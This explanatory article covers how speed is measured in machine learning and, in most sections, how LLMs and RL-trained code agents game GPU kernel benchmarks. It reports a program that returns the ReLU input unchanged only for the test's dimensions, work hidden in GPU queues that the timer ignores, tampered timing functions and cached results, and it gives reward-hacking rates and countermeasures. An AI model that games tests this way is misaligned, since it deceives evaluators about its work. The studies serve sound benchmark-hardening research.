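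For example, suppose a model consists of 200 operations and each takes 0.05 milliseconds to send to the GPU, or 10 milliseconds in total. If the arithmetic for one sentence takes 2 milliseconds, the latency is about 10 milliseconds. Halving the FLOPs or buying a GPU that is twice as fast leaves it at 10. With 64 sentences at once, the arithmetic takes 128 milliseconds, and halving the FLOPs nearly halves the latency.

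Fernandez and colleagues observed that with small inputs, the latency of BERT, a language model, and ResNet-50, an image model, stayed constant as the amount of arithmetic grew. Making BERT's layers wider added many FLOPs but no delay, while adding layers slowed the model down. The Funnel Transformer was slower than BERT, although it needs fewer operations. Two frameworks that prepare the whole model in advance and can merge several operations into one were on average 34% and 71% faster than PyTorch on single inputs at reduced precision.

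FLOPs predict latency less well as GPUs get faster, because arithmetic then takes up less of the total time. These tests used GPUs and frameworks from 2022 or earlier, and BERT is tiny compared with current LLMs, so the input sizes at which FLOPs stop predicting latency will be different today. FLOPs may still predict costs well for a company that processes many requests together, since this keeps its GPUs busy with arithmetic.

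### Training time as a target

Dehghani and colleagues explicitly apply Goodhart's law to training time, which they expect people to game once it becomes the main measure. One way to game it is to lower the learning rate early. The network then reaches good accuracy quickly but ends up much less accurate than the same network trained on a longer schedule. Weakening the penalty on large weights has a similar effect. A team that compares settings after a few hours would choose the ones that do worse in a full training run.

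The number of training steps is even easier to manipulate than training time, because a developer can choose a training method that does more work in each step. Claims that a new method does "almost as well" with a fraction of the compute can also be unfair. The developers of the older method may never have tried to reduce its compute use, and with the same tuning it might reach that slightly lower accuracy just as quickly.

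The MLPerf competition prevents many of these tricks by comparing how long methods take to train the same model to the same quality. But the result applies only to that model and that level of quality. If the target is 75% accuracy, the fastest method might never reach 76%, while a slower one might do so easily. Dehghani and colleagues add that methods that seem fast attract more users, who then optimise them further, so a method that first looked faster because of a flawed measure can later become faster in practice.

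### How a kernel benchmark measures speed-up

In these examples, people choose the measure and adjust the settings. The pressure to score well can be much stronger when developers reward AI systems for writing programs that run fast.

Many such systems write GPU *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a model's individual calculations. A faster kernel speeds up every model that uses it. KernelBench, the best-known benchmark for this work, tests whether a model can write faster replacements for 250 calculations written in PyTorch. The replacements are written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Of the 250 problems, 100 are single operations, 100 are chains of operations and 50 are complete neural networks.

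For each replacement, the benchmark computes

speed-up = time of the PyTorch version / time of the new program.

The check has three steps:

1. A compiler turns the new program into a form that the GPU can run.
2. Both versions process the same random inputs. The new program passes if its outputs match PyTorch's within a small tolerance.
3. After a few warm-up runs, the benchmark times the program repeatedly and takes the average.

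The reported speed-up also depends on how researchers average the results. If one program is twice as fast as PyTorch and another takes twice as long, the ordinary mean of their speed-ups is 1.25, which suggests an improvement. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two speed-ups and takes the square root, is 1.

A high speed-up indicates a better program only if the PyTorch version it is compared with is reasonably fast, the test inputs reveal mistakes, and the timing includes all the work. Researchers have found serious faults in the PyTorch baselines, the tests and the timing.

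### A slow baseline and a narrow test

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) corrected the baseline and the test inputs, then measured how much of the models' apparent success remained. The study tested seven LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote five programs per problem without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted.

The researchers first made the PyTorch version faster. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have units for multiplying matrices, called Tensor Cores, but PyTorch doesn't use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers unless the user turns on a setting. Turning it on makes results slightly less precise, which rarely matters in neural networks. KernelBench had left it off, so a program could appear much faster than PyTorch just by calling NVIDIA's library with the setting on.

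The test normally used random numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs. Zhang and colleagues then added three hidden versions, in which they multiplied these inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1. A program had to pass all four versions, but the researchers still timed it only on the original inputs.

With both changes, the average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Its programs had seemed 43% faster than PyTorch but took about 14% longer. None of the seven models reached an average of 1 at any level of difficulty. The cause of GPT-5.5's drop depended on the kind of problem.

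| Problems | Original speed-up | Loss from faster baseline | Loss from hidden inputs | Corrected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 23% | 15% | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 47% | 3% | 0.85 |

The setting speeds up only matrix multiplication and convolution, which take up most of the chains' running time. Many of the single operations use neither, and they are simple enough for a model to find a shortcut that works only on the usual inputs.

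The faster baseline alone affected 21.2% of the 250 problems, the hidden inputs alone affected 11.6%, and both affected another 2.4%. A problem counts if even one of the seven models was affected, so these figures aren't the failure rate of any one model. For the baseline, an effect counts only if a speed-up fell by at least half.

The evaluators erred in using a slow baseline. A program that used Tensor Cores gave acceptable results and ran in the time recorded, but the benchmark compared it with a version of PyTorch that few careful users would run. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores automatically, GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of 1.63 on chains of operations, so models can beat a sensible baseline in some conditions.

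The corrected baseline is still lenient because it does not use PyTorch's compile option, which can merge operations automatically. Zhang and colleagues left this option off to stay close to the original benchmark, and they expect that turning it on would make the models' programs look worse on the more complex problems.

#### When the same idea succeeds and fails

A program's speed can be hard to predict from the work it saves, as one chain of operations shows. The PyTorch version multiplies two matrices, then applies four smaller steps and writes out a result after each. GPT-5.5 merged the smaller steps into one program, which avoids most of the reading and writing of intermediate results. Its version ran at 0.21 times the speed of the PyTorch version with 32-bit numbers and 1.70 times with 16-bit numbers.

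Zhang and colleagues explain that the matrix multiplication takes about 0.8 milliseconds in the 32-bit version and 0.4 in the 16-bit version, while the other steps take about 0.15 in both, so the time saved on those steps is a larger share of the 16-bit total. However, removing those steps entirely would speed up the 32-bit version by a factor of only 1.19 and the 16-bit version by 1.38. The explanation therefore accounts for neither the severe slowdown nor the full gain. The model also wrote the two programs separately, so other differences between them may have contributed.

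### Returning the input unchanged

The most extreme result in the study came from *ReLU*, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The usual test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged whenever the input had the dimensions used in the test. The program passed the test with a 374-fold speed-up.

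With the inputs multiplied by −1, the fault is obvious. For an input of −0.5, ReLU should give 0, but the program returns −0.5.

The program used the shortcut only for inputs of the size in the known test and ran a real ReLU kernel for any other size. Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence of deliberate gaming. The prompt had shown the model how the benchmark generated its inputs, so the model could find the shortcut without trial and error. The code alone doesn't establish intention, but it does show that the program fits the test rather than the ReLU operation.

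To expose the fault, the researchers had to keep the dimensions the same and change the values. More tests on positive numbers could not have revealed a fault that affects only negative ones, and the program behaved correctly when the dimensions varied.

A single extreme result distorts the ordinary mean much more than the geometric mean. If 99 of 100 problems have a speed-up of 1 and the other has a speed-up of 374, the geometric mean is about 1.06 and the ordinary mean is about 4.7.

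#### Mistakes that look like gaming

Some of the programs that failed the hidden inputs had ordinary numerical faults and were not gaming the test. For one problem, GPT-5.5's program computed a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. This formula is mathematically correct, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. If the mean is 10,000 and the variance is 1, the computer subtracts 100,000,000 from 100,000,001, and with about seven digits of precision it stores both as the same number. The program passed on the usual inputs and failed when the researchers multiplied them by 3 or 0.01.

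The hidden inputs therefore test correctness well, but they don't show how many programs deliberately exploit the test, and they can miss exploits. Zhang and colleagues had two LLMs inspect the code of the 453 programs that still appeared faster than PyTorch after both corrections. Both LLMs flagged the same six programs, and a manual review confirmed that four were exploiting the test. The true number could be higher, since both LLMs were among the seven models under test and may overlook the same tricks.

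In three problems, the calculation gave zero for every input, so a program that immediately returned zeros was correct and could appear 30 to 200 times faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues removed these problems because correctness tests could not detect this shortcut.

### Work that the clock misses

A program can also pass every correctness test and appear fast because the benchmark times it wrongly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found this when they trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with the speed-up on KernelBench as the reward. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks at once, but the benchmark timed only the main one. In an early version of the experiment, 82 of the 250 programs put work in other queues, so the timer stopped before that work had finished. The average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, with no improvement in the actual computation.

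The researchers made the clock wait for all the queues. They also had another model inspect any program with a sudden jump in reward, and limited how much an unusually high reward could influence training. They found several other kinds of fault:

- Some programs postponed the calculation until after the timing had ended.
- Some reduced the size of the task.
- Some stored an earlier result and returned it again.

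Users of the published code, not the researchers, discovered the postponed calculations. Other faults may remain even after a developer has fixed every known one.

After these corrections, Li and colleagues reported an arithmetic mean speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. A single program with a speed-up of 120 contributes almost 0.5 to the mean, so the median better represents a typical result.

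Some of the large speed-ups are real but depend on an inefficient original program. One PyTorch program multiplied each row of a matrix by its own number. It put those numbers on the diagonal of a second matrix, filled the rest with zeros, and multiplied the two matrices in full. The trained model's program multiplied each row directly and was 64 times faster. It does the intended calculation, but an experienced programmer would probably not have written the slow version.

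Li and colleagues checked each program on 1,000 random inputs instead of the usual five. This makes an accidental pass less likely but doesn't solve the ReLU problem if all the inputs are positive. None of these studies retested the CUDA-L1 programs with the corrected baseline and hidden inputs, so it isn't known how much of the reported speed-up would remain.

#### A stricter benchmark

Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark with many more safeguards. They collected 235 problems from recent AI models and had AI agents optimise them. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

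| Kind of fault | Programs | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the problem specified | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altering the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work in a queue that the clock did not follow | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored result | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The safeguards include fresh inputs for every run, checks on the timing functions, and an LLM that inspects the code. The 14.5% covers only the faults these checks detected, and the LLM may have rejected some legitimate programs. The rate isn't comparable with the 82 of 250 programs in CUDA-L1, which all exploited the same fault after being trained with rewards for doing so.

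Reduced precision, the most common fault here, is close to what Zhang and colleagues accepted as normal practice when they switched on the faster PyTorch setting. Whether it counts as gaming depends on what the program's users need. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision for some problems if the results stay within a tight tolerance. Without the precision cases, their rate would be about 8%.

### Distance from the hardware limit

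A speed-up depends as much on the original program as on the new one. Lin and colleagues therefore also calculated the shortest time in which the hardware could possibly finish each problem. A GPU has to do the arithmetic and move the data, and at best it does both at once, so the limit is

*T* = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second).

By this formula, FLOPs are a good guide to speed only if the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data. In the ReLU problem, the input takes up 6.4 gigabytes, and a program that actually computes the ReLU has to read all of it and write a result of the same size. The GPU in that study can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the lower limit on the running time is 2.7 milliseconds, far longer than the arithmetic takes. The program that returned its input had a speed-up of 374 over PyTorch, so it could have taken at least that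 long only if PyTorch had needed about a second or more. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason to check the program or the calculation of the limit.

Across the benchmark, a program's speed-up was almost unrelated to how close it came to the hardware limit, with a correlation of 0.10. Some programs ran 10 times faster than the original but still took more than 10 times as long as the hardware limit.

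Their proposed replacement, the *SOL score* (for "speed of light"), compares the new time *T*ₖ with a baseline time *T*_b and the limit *T*:

*S* = (*T*_b − *T*) / ((*T*ₖ − *T*) + (*T*_b − *T*)).

A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Two invented programs show that the baseline still matters:

| Program | Baseline time | New time | Hardware limit | Speed-up | SOL score |
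|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 ms | 12 ms | 1 ms | 10 | 0.92 |
| B | 1.5 ms | 1.05 ms | 1 ms | 1.43 | 0.91 |

Program B is within 5% of the limit, while program A takes 12 times as long as necessary. They score about the same because each has closed about nine-tenths of the gap between its own baseline and the limit. A slow baseline can inflate the SOL score too. Lin and colleagues plan to reduce this problem by using the agents' best programs as baselines and replacing them as better ones appear.

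They validate the score by its correlation with the share of the gap that a program closes, which is 0.98, compared with 0.81 for speed-up. This is weaker support than it seems, because their experiment used the original program as the baseline, which makes the score exactly 1/(2 − *h*), where *h* is the share of the gap closed. The two had to correlate strongly, however well the programs performed.

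### Gains that disappear in a full model

A kernel can be correct and run faster when tested alone without speeding up the model that contains it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues studied this problem in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they later included as an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026). Three language models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, each repeatedly rewrote a program, tested it and built on the highest-scoring versions for 100 steps.

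For 43 kernel problems, the agents saw the speed-up of each kernel on its own. The researchers then inserted the kernel into complete models and measured how fast those models trained. For ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest tasks such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw their score on a few test cases, and the researchers scored the solutions on the full set.

A run counted as *reward hacking* if the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs.

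These rates include legitimate programs. If a kernel accounts for 2% of a model's training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, and small variations between runs could easily hide that gain. The study would then count a correct and useful improvement as reward hacking. Its figures are good evidence that a kernel's speed-up in isolation is a poor guide to its value in a complete model, but they don't show how often the agents exploited a fault in the test.

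As the agents continued, the gap between the share of kernel problems with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The abstract describes these figures as rates of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as this gap.

More steps give an agent more chances to exploit the test, but also more chances to find a real improvement in a kernel that hardly affects the full model. Either would widen the difference. The figures show that visible gains became common much faster than real ones, but not that the programs became worse on the hidden test, as answers did in the experiments on overoptimisation.

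#### Asking the model to check itself

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by giving the model the history of its changes and scores at certain points and asking it to judge whether it was exploiting the test. They included any warning in later prompts. The table shows the share of runs in which only the visible score improved.

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel problems | ALE-Bench |
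|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On kernels, reviewing 15% of the steps helped considerably, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. Such a narrow optimum has no obvious explanation, so the result may not replicate. Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on kernels but the highest on ALE-Bench. The reviews also left the incentive unchanged, since the agent still kept the programs with the best visible score.

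#### Choosing agents by hidden results

In a later experiment, the same group changed the selection criterion. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent rewrote the code that controls another. Each new version worked on a set of research tasks using the visible scores, but the system kept a rewrite only if the results improved on data the version had not seen. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

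The researchers then tested three versions of the agent on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to be trained that had not influenced the selection. The share with only a visible gain fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the final one. The share was also 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

The drop from 55% to 32% is about nine of the 38 combinations in one run of the experiment, so it is only modest evidence that selecting on hidden results reduces gaming. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which of the rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is an instruction in the final version telling the model that its programs would face a private test and that it should prefer solutions that work generally. The final version also fixed a scoring program that had been failing every test case whenever one crashed.
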